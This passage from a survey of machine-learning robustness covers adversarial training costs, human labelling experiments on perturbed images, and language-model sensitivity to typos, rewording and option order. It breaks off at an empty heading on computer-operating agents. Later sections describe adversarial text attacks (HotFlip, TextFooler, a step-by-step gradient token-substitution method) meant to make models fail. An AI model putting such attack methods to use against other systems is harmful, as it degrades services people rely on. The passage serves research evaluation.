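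Another approach is to train on the worst part of a random sample. The version PRBench tested draws 20 random perturbations per image and reduces the average loss over the most harmful of them. The resulting ResNet-18 scored 33.45% under 20 steps of PGD, but 0% under both AutoAttack and an attack with a different loss. A gap like this is a typical sign of gradient masking.

AT-PR, a 2025 method, stays closer to adversarial training. It runs PGD from several starting points, measures the size of the error region around each error it finds, and trains on the error with the largest region. Removing large error regions should lower the failure rate under both random noise and attack. In PRBench, AT-PR had 86.35% clean accuracy, 44.01% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.46% probabilistic robustness at radius 0.12. Compared with standard adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher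 and its accuracy under attack was 2.3 points lower. Each pass took 160 seconds instead of 30.

A simpler variant in the same benchmark, KL-PGD, did about as well in much less training time. It alters inputs to change the network's output probabilities as much as possible, whatever the right label is, and then trains on the altered inputs in the usual way. It reached 87.55%, 44.77% and 94.72% on the same three measures and took 27 seconds per pass.

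Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a mathematical lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Their attack adds random noise at every step while it seeks inputs that have a high loss and lie close to the original image. They then weight each perturbed image by exp(−βL), where L is its loss, so that extreme cases count for less. They compare the method with standard adversarial training on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10:

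| Measure | Standard adversarial training | Probabilistic adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.00% | 82.44% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 45.80% | 32.53% |
| Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.12 | 92.55% | 93.43% |
| Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.20 | 77.03% | 80.62% |

The method loses 13 points of accuracy under attack and gains one to four points under random noise, a trade-off that may suit some uses. The comparison leaves out plain noise training, the method that needs the least compute to improve accuracy under random noise.

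The effect of the weighting is uncertain. With the suggested β of 0.001, an image with a loss of 10 has a weight only 1% lower than an image with a loss near zero. Yet Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report that removing the weights lowered probabilistic robustness by about three points for one CIFAR-100 network. Such a small difference in weights seems unlikely to cause a drop that large, and variation between training runs may explain some of it.

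Their results also show that these comparisons depend on the set-up. In their experiments, AT-PR had lower clean accuracy than standard adversarial training (80.33% against 82.00%), whereas PRBench found the opposite. AT-PR's accuracy under PGD was about five points lower than standard adversarial training's.

### The price in clean accuracy

PRBench's adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 11 points less clean accuracy than the ordinarily trained one. To measure how typical such losses are, Bunzel compared 184 of the 186 models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related design, subtracting the ordinary network's published clean accuracy from the robust model's.

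| Test | Mean change in clean accuracy | Mean change, exact design matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | −3.50 points | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −7.59 points | −7.92 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | −8.52 points | −8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −17.47 points | −13.96 points |

The second column matters because 94 of the 184 comparisons use a related design rather than an exact match. Counting only exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 figure most, but only ten of the 38 CIFAR-100 models have an exact match.

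The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. Telling a maple from an oak probably depends more on fine detail than telling a truck from a frog, and adversarial training discourages networks from using such detail.

Bunzel compared published scores and did not retrain the networks, so the differences don't come from adversarial training alone. Some robust models had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked, which would make the loss from adversarial training look too small. For ImageNet, Bunzel also took the scores for ordinary networks from an older training recipe when a better one existed. PRBench trained both versions of each network, so its comparison is cleaner, but it covers fewer models.

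The loss in accuracy also varies widely within each test. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, it ranges from 0.11 to 15.76 points. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has one of the smallest losses relative to the best ordinary models.

Wang, Ye and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training by changing how it treats images near the decision boundary. They identified training images whose predicted class an attack could change with a perturbation one tenth of the usual maximum size. Limiting the perturbations on these images to that size during training hardly affected the network's final robustness and improved its clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images made the network much less robust. Full-size perturbations of the most fragile images seem to complicate the boundary without making the network more robust.

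Their method therefore weakens the attack on fragile images. It also adds a loss term based on two altered copies of each image, such as a flipped one and a cropped one. Both copies are attacked and then blended, and the network is trained to give the blend an output midway between its outputs for the unattacked copies. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.69% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three runs. The gain in clean accuracy is small compared with the gap of about ten points to ordinary training.

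### Whether the price is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no training method can avoid a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In their example, each input has one strong cue and many weak ones. The strong cue is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Each weak cue is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +η or −η, depending on the label.

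With 10,000 weak cues and η = 0.03, each cue is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An adversary who can change every value by 0.06 moves the mean of each weak cue from +0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, which reduces the average's accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue keeps its 95% accuracy under the same attack.

No cleverer classifier escapes the problem. To be right more than 95% of the time, it must sometimes trust the weak cues when they contradict the strong one, and the adversary can make them point the wrong way on every input. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the classifier's error rate on clean inputs is d, then

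$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\;d$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof holds for data of this form, but photographs may be different. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distances between images in common datasets and found that images from different classes are further apart than twice the usual budgets. If that holds for every possible image of those classes, then a classifier that copies the label of the nearest possible image is always right, and no perturbation within the budget can change its answer. Accuracy and robustness are then compatible in principle, and the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods. Yang and colleagues attribute it to methods that don't make the network's output vary smoothly enough, or that do so on training images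 but not on new ones.

The distances in a dataset can't show that the classes themselves are well separated, because in thousands of dimensions almost any sample of realistic size is. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the example of Tsipras and colleagues, even the closest pair with opposite labels will typically differ by more than 4 in at least one value, far more than the 0.12 needed to keep the classes apart. The sample would pass the separation test, yet the trade-off provably exists, because new inputs from the two classes can fall anywhere.

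Training results support Yang and colleagues more directly. In PRBench, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 25 points more accurate under PGD on its training images than on new ones. Yang and colleagues describe this same problem, in which learned robustness fails to carry over to new images. More data and larger networks also improve both clean accuracy and robustness. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on a very large set of artificial images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.83% and 46.34% for the ResNet-18. Most of the loss in clean accuracy for networks like the ResNet-18 is therefore avoidable. Neither the proofs nor the experiments rule out a smaller trade-off for the best possible classifier on photographs.

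## Experiments with people: whether the right answer really stays the same

Attacks, certificates and adversarial training all depend on the assumption that a perturbation within the budget leaves the true label unchanged. If an allowed perturbation turns a handwritten 3 into something people read as a 5, the evaluation wrongly counts a model as fooled for predicting "5" and as correct for predicting "3". Running the model can't reveal this mistake, so researchers show the altered images to people and ask what they see.

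### Too sensitive or too invariant

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguished two ways a model can fail. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes while the true class stays the same, and too invariant if its answer stays the same while the true class changes. They called inputs that expose the second failure invariance-based adversarial examples.

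To produce such inputs, they built an ImageNet network that discards no information, so they could run it backwards from its final values to an image. Only the first 1,000 final values, the class scores, affect the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining values from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. The network classified about as well as ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient-based search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152.

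Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that without a limit the attack is trivial, since any digit that a classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered version of every real 8. They therefore added a budget. With f(x) for the model's answer, c(x) for the true label and x′ for the changed input, their definition requires

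$$f(x')=f(x),\qquad c(x')\neq c(x),\qquad \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The changed input must also belong to some class, so an unreadable smudge does not qualify. On every input that qualifies, the model is right under the corrupted-instance definition and wrong under the error-region definition.

### Why no budget separates the two failures

Tramèr and colleagues argue that we cannot use a norm to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In one ImageNet photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. When random noise of the same length is spread over the whole photograph, it still shows a goldfinch.

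If a tester sets the budget below 19, a model can pass the test even though it is too sensitive and fails on the harmless noise. With a budget of 19 or more, a model can pass only if it calls the pineapple a goldfinch, and such a model is too invariant.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as perfect classification, because anyone who had one could store one labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example.

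The argument rules out a budget that covers every harmless change and no harmful one, but a small budget can still be valid. If ε is smaller than the shortest perturbation that changes any image's true label, the expected answer in a robustness test at ε is always correct. Experiments are needed to find out whether the usual budgets are that small.

### Digits that changed for people but not for models

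Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models withstood large perturbations. Their automated attack, which extends one from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), never consults a model:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Slightly rotate and shift training digits of other classes, and find the one that then lies closest to the test digit.
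3. Move the test digit towards it, within the budget.

The researchers made 100 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, 100 with a budget of 0.4, and 100 under the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change and lets each change by any amount. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

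| Change | Share of images with a new agreed label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The labellers were reliable on the unmodified digits. They all gave the same answer for 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The gap between 37% and 88% suggests that the automated attack misses many label changes that the budget allows.

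The researchers next ran several models on the images that people had relabelled. This table gives the share on which each model agreed with the new label:

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Mądry's, trained at ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Both robust models did worse than the undefended one in every column. The middle column is based on few images, because the automated attack changed the agreed label of only 21. But the pattern also held across a series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, where a larger budget led to less agreement with people. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

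The clearest case is a certified network from 2019, which is proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the human label 63% of the time. On the hand-made images it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it defines accuracy by the original labels, even for images where people no longer consider those labels right.

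Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network can learn such stability without losing accuracy on ordinary test digits because MNIST is a cleaned-up dataset whose digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. Among such digits, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good clue that the digit is an 8, although a person would never define an 8 that way. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 doesn't affect this clue much. The researchers tried to discourage such clues by also rotating and shifting the digits during training. This raised agreement with people, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

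A budget of 0.4 amounts to 102 brightness steps out of 255, so these results don't show whether changes of eight steps are safe on colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues (2018) in which changes of 25 steps, about three times the usual budget of eight, reliably misled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images.

### The usual CIFAR-10 budget

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the standard budget of 8/255 in their study of how robustness grows with scale. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the clean versions.

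Participants' average accuracy on the attacked images was about 64%, roughly a quarter lower than on the clean ones. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that participants would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. They conclude that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label.

That figure includes some errors that the attack did not cause. The same people misread more than a tenth of the clean versions, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, and those errors account for about three of the ten points. The researchers also made a stricter count, in which they treated an image as still valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people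 gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed nothing clear.

Three raters from the research team are a small sample, and they knew the purpose of the study. The assumption about the other 7,371 images is untested and probably makes the human estimate too high, because people misread some small images even without an attack.

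The study still changes what a perfect score means. Robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network gives it the original label under every allowed perturbation, so the test is wrong for that image if even one of those perturbations changes the true class. A network could reach 100% only by giving the old label to pictures in which people see something else, or nothing at all, so a perfect score would be evidence of too much invariance.

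Current networks are far from that point. Of the 2,629 images that fooled Bartoldson's network, 1,902 were still valid, so most of its errors were real. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

### When changes made for models also sway people

An attack on a network can draw a false object that people recognise, although researchers have long described adversarial perturbations as meaningless to people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found an early sign that people and networks share a weakness. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does, then searched for perturbations of up to 32 brightness steps that fooled all ten at once. In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture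 for about 70 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on either clean pictures or control pictures, to which the researchers had added the same perturbation upside down. The control matters because the flipped perturbation degrades the picture just as much, but it changed the answers of test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. In another condition, neither answer was right: people might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attack's target more than half the time. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object, so Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the true class had not changed.

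Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph, such as an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. When the changes were only two brightness steps, people chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials, slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. A network that had played no part in making the images chose it on 85.3%. When people were asked to name the object instead, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. Changes this small can slightly influence people's judgements in the predicted direction, but they rarely change the label people give.

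Perturbations computed on robust networks affect people much more than those computed on ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At an ℓ2 length of 30, perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected the answers, while those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 moved about 90% of answers away from the original class. When the perturbations were designed to produce one particular answer, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Perturbations designed only to move answers away from the original class had nearly the same effect at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

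An adversarially trained network ignores many faint patterns, so an attack on it has to alter shapes and textures that people also use. This probably explains why Bartoldson and colleagues found so many invalid images at a modest perturbation budget. The need to alter these features is also good evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception. The match is incomplete, since perturbations had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on a similar robust network.

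The ℓ2 length of 30 is large for an attack. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by about 20 brightness steps, whereas the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows changes of at most 4 steps, or an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't show that the usual ImageNet tests use false labels. But it supports the argument against norms, because people easily recognise objects under random noise of the same length.

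Some apparent agreement between people and networks comes from the way an experiment is set up. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images was weak and varied greatly between images. Participants often seemed to make educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. With those factors controlled, agreement fell almost to chance. This is a good reason to distrust studies without such controls, but it applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues, who in one experiment showed the same pair of images with two different questions and found that the choice depended on the question.

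### Images built to divide robust classifiers

If adversarial training makes networks more like people, robust networks should also agree with people on unfamiliar images. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. For each pair of networks, they used a picture generator to search for images that the first network confidently placed in one class, such as "lion", and the second confidently placed in another, such as "race car". The search used only the networks' outputs, so masked gradients could not distort its results. They collected 1,008 images, three for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs.

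Sixty people judged the images online without a time limit. Ten people judged each image, choosing between the two classes and reporting how certain they were. Each network predicted individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images built against it. The majority choice of the other judges predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images where all ten judges agreed.

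How the researchers selected the images partly explains this result. For every image, two networks gave different answers and people could choose only between those two, so each human choice agreed with exactly one of the two networks. The average agreement across the four networks therefore had to be about 50%, regardless of how well they recognize images. But a single network could have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation where one network's outputs determined the human choices, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The informative result is that none of the four networks stood out as closer to people than the others.

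Networks that weren't used to build an image give a fairer estimate of the general gap between networks and people. The original four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images built against the other networks. On average, 17 more robust networks from RobustBench agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is still large, but the images come from a search for disagreement, so it doesn't estimate how often people and networks disagree about ordinary photographs.

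Among the 17 networks, higher accuracy under attack was not associated with closer agreement with people, though a group this small could hide a moderate link. The generated images also lie outside the small neighbourhoods around photographs that adversarial training covers. Reznik and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with that of Gaziv and colleagues. In earlier work that they cite, on smaller images, people mostly sided with the robust network when it and an ordinary network disagreed about an image. Adversarial training seems to remove some differences between networks and human vision and leave many others. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reaches a similar conclusion, but it uses collections of photographs as its human standard and includes no experiment with people.

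### People and networks on degraded images

The usual comparison for noise and blur is simpler because researchers can show people and networks the same degraded pictures and count the errors. For a long time, people made clearly fewer errors. *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* summarises many experiments in which people recognised objects through heavy noise and blur, while standard networks did poorly.

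Recent networks have closed much of that gap. For LAION-C, the set of six artificial distortions described earlier, Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory and collected 11,400 answers. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose among 16 classes. The best networks roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every network on the most severe vertical lines. On stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard, the best networks were far ahead.

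The comparison slightly favours the networks, because the best network was chosen from 58 and the best person from only 19, and the people had a time limit. It also leaves out plain noise and blur. Veerabadran and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks already did better than people on some kinds of noise, so people are no longer always more robust.

Similar accuracy doesn't mean similar vision. Li and colleagues compared errors image by image with a measure called error consistency:

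$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of images on which a person and a network are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If each is right on 80% of images, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they are right or wrong together on 80% of images, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. On LAION-C, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4, no higher than for older networks, so the gain in accuracy had not made the networks' mistakes more like people's.

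*An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* suggests one reason, which is that people recognise objects from a narrow band of detail, neither the finest nor the coarsest, while most networks use a broad range. Training for robustness pushes a network to give a noisy picture the same internal description as a clean one, but the areas of the human brain that recognise objects still respond to the noise, though more weakly.

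Severe corruption also changes what "the right answer" means, because these tests use the label of the original photograph whether or not anyone can still see the object. At the highest severities in LAION-C, either people or a standard network did no better than guessing. Yet when Li and colleagues trained a large network on the six distortions, its accuracy on the sticker distortion rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so many pictures that the network had misclassified still contained enough information to identify the object. Human labellers can decide whether a faint perturbation has turned a 3 into a 5, but they are less reliable at judging what a heavily damaged photograph originally showed.

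## Tests on language models: typing errors, rewording and chosen substitutions

It is harder to tell with text than with images whether a change preserves the correct answer. A pixel's brightness can change by one step out of 255, but the smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole character. No norm separates edits that change the meaning from edits that preserve it, because one character can reverse the meaning and a complete rewording can keep it. Testers therefore use several substitutes for a norm, each of which can fail in a different way.

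### What counts as a small change

Take the sentence "The ship is now safe to board."

| Change | Result | Characters edited | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | The shup is now safe to board. | 1 | same |
| Synonym | The vessel is now safe to board. | 5 | same |
| Negation | The ship is not safe to board. | 1 | reversed |
| Double negation | The ship is no longer unsafe to board. | 9 | same |

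The third column gives the edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace. A budget of one edit allows the negation but excludes the synonym, and a larger budget still allows the negation.

Edit distance is also a poor guide to how much the input changes for the model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a misspelt word often splits into several unusual pieces. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a maths problem that typing errors lengthened from 48 to 63 tokens. The model's answer changed from 14, which was right, to 4.

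A second substitute is similarity of meaning. A sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and testers accept a change if the two lists are close enough. The sentences with "now" and "not" share six of their seven words, so an encoder may rate them as very similar. *WADBERT* (2026) reports similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.97 out of 1 for altered web requests used to test a detector of malicious traffic. It cautions that such scores don't guarantee that an altered request is still valid or still an attack.

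Some testers check logical implication instead. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) requires an altered question to imply the original, then uses a language model to judge whether the meaning is intact. Implication in one direction isn't enough by itself, since "The ship is now safe to board and sails at noon" implies "The ship is now safe to board" but adds a fact. The judging model may also misread the same sentences that the model under test misreads.

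Human checks are the most direct, but people can only read a sample. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. A model judged 100 altered questions for each combination of benchmark and type of change, and three experts labelled 35 for each of the riskiest combinations. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

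### Typing, transcription and scanning errors

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites PromptRobust, a 2023 benchmark on which typing and grammar errors cut older models' performance by roughly 20% to 33%. Newer models still lose accuracy, but usually less.

Zhu and colleagues put one typing error in a tenth of the words in each question, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent letters. Their four tests cover reading comprehension, physical common sense, continuing a passage and grade-school maths. They used 1,000 questions per test for the open models and 100 for OpenAI's models. The table gives average accuracy over the four tests.

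| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Inserting fillers such as "um" made the questions longer but hardly affected the open models, so the damage comes from the broken words rather than the extra length.

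Some of the measured loss probably comes from a fault in the test. Zhu and colleagues describe their typing errors as preserving meaning, but a swap can turn 14 into 41, which may make the original answer to a maths problem wrong. They examined 237 cases in which an open model had solved the clean problem. Swapped characters made the answer wrong in 77% of the cases where a swap hit a number. They also made it wrong in 33% of the other cases, so invalid questions can't explain the whole effect.

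A controlled experiment shows that the location of the errors matters more than their number. Zhu and colleagues took maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and put the same amount of damage in different places. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points when the damage was in the irrelevant sentence and by 21 points when it was in the part needed for the solution. Correcting the spelling beforehand didn't reliably help. When one model rewrote the questions itself, its accuracy on reading comprehension fell from 73% to 13%, because it also changed passages that the questions depended on.

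Other tests found smaller losses. Romanou and colleagues report that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French text. Heavy alterations lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 points on average, and heavy typing errors lowered it by 0.89 to 4.02 points. The task probably explains some of this variation. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that Qwen models' scores on a test of logical inference hardly changed with 10% noise, but their score on multilingual maths problems fell from about 40 to 27 with 70% noise.

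Speech-recognition and scanning errors can harm a model's performance less than typing errors do. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 maths problems in several versions. It solved 95% of the clean ones, 93% with words replaced by others that sound alike, 91% with characters confused as in scanned text, and 79% with swapped letters. The sound-alike and scanning errors were simulated, and real transcripts can be worse. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that a single wrong character from a speech recogniser can change which question the speaker seems to ask. In *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of Persian speech, transcription errors steadily worsened results on tasks where the answer must convey the content of the speech, but had little item-by-item effect on multiple-choice reasoning.

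### Rewording and formatting

Early tests found that small changes to a prompt's wording or formatting could have large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with the best wording of a request than with the worst. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing the single character that separates worked examples in a prompt shifted scores by up to 30 points.

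Romanou and colleagues tested several kinds of prompt changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes include typing errors, split words and deleted function words. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. Each figure is the loss in percentage points from the most harmful change of its kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

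| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The table shows the worst change in each group, so it overstates the loss from a typical change. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, even though it altered far more characters than a typing error. This result may overstate the models' robustness, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and, as Romanou and colleagues point out, may have put the questions into more standard language.

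Even small losses can matter when people compare models. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though their scores were close and the ranking counted as altered even if only one pair swapped places.

### The order of the options

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changes no words and rarely changes which option is correct, except when an option refers to the others, such as "all of the above". Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through every position. GPT-4.1 mini answered 81.8% correctly overall but changed its choice at least once on 20.3% of questions. The figures were 84.5% and 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 59.1% and 54.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only 78 of the questions had an option that refers to the others, too few to explain how often the models changed their choices.

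Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to the same position in about 14,000 MMLU questions, then repeated the test for each of the other positions. When models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. The gap was often larger in other languages. In Chinese, it was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2, even when the model was told to reason step by step.

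Li and colleagues conclude that models with extended reasoning are nearly unaffected by position. Their measure can't fully support this, because accuracy can be the same at every position while individual answers change. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama to reason, the differences in accuracy between positions nearly disappeared, but the model still changed its answer on 53% of questions.

Recent models still have this problem. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested models on 2,000 samples of an image-based task. The ordinary language models gave the same answer under all three random orders on only 55% to 57% of the samples. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was 1.1 to 1.5 points more accurate with the original order than with shuffled orders.

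Reordering the options can do much more damage in decision models, which quickly pick one option from a list, for example to route a customer's request. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared average accuracy over many orders with the share of questions answered correctly under every order tested. For ten models on a hard set of knowledge questions, the second figure was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than the first. For OpenAI's Decisions API, it was 2.2% lower when choosing among four possible customer intents and 55.8% lower when choosing among 151.

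I think that last comparison exaggerates the effect of longer lists. Liu and colleagues tested as many orders as there were options, so a model had 151 chances to fail a question with 151 options. If it failed each order independently 1% of the time, it would pass every order on 96% of four-option questions but on only 22% of 151-option questions. Real failures aren't independent, but some of the increase in failures must come from testing more orders.

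### Substitutions chosen to cause errors

An attacker can also search for substitutions that make the model fail. *destroR* (2025) describes HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to choose the characters or words that raise the loss most. TextFooler needs only the model's outputs. It ranks words by their influence on the answer, then replaces them with synonyms that pass a similarity check. The attacks in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) use a chatbot's stated confidence to choose changes. One attack tries five synonyms for a word and keeps whichever lowers that confidence most.

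These attacks still work on ordinary tasks. The malicious-traffic detector in *WADBERT* kept between 63% and 84% accuracy under several word-substitution attacks, and was least accurate against one that used gradients. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o judged the quality of long answers, and the DeepWordBug attack reduced its performance by 9% to 10% relative to the unaltered text.

To find out how much the choice of words adds, one needs random changes of equal size. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, provide such a comparison for 300 passages from Wikipedia and six small models:

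1. Pick 5% or 30% of the token positions at random.
2. At each position, use the gradient to list the 50 replacements that should raise the loss most.
3. Try all 50 and keep the worst, if it raises the loss.
4. For comparison, put a random token at every position that the attack changed.

The loss here is cross-entropy averaged over the tokens, so it is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. GPT-2's loss on clean text was 3.92. Changing up to 5% of tokens raised it to 4.81 with random replacements and 5.38 with chosen ones. With a limit of 30%, the losses were 8.52 and 11.03. Chosen tokens raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as random ones at the 5% limit and 1.5 times as much at the 30% limit. Chosen tokens raised the loss more than random ones in all six models.

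This is a far smaller advantage than the factor of 55 in the linear image example, but the two aren't directly comparable. The attacker could choose the replacement tokens but not their positions, and replacing a token at random is already a severe change that often makes a sentence meaningless. The loss also appears to include the model's error in predicting the inserted tokens themselves. An experiment that restricted both random and chosen replacements to synonyms and measured accuracy on a task would be a better test of attacks that a reader might overlook.

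### Agents that operate a computer

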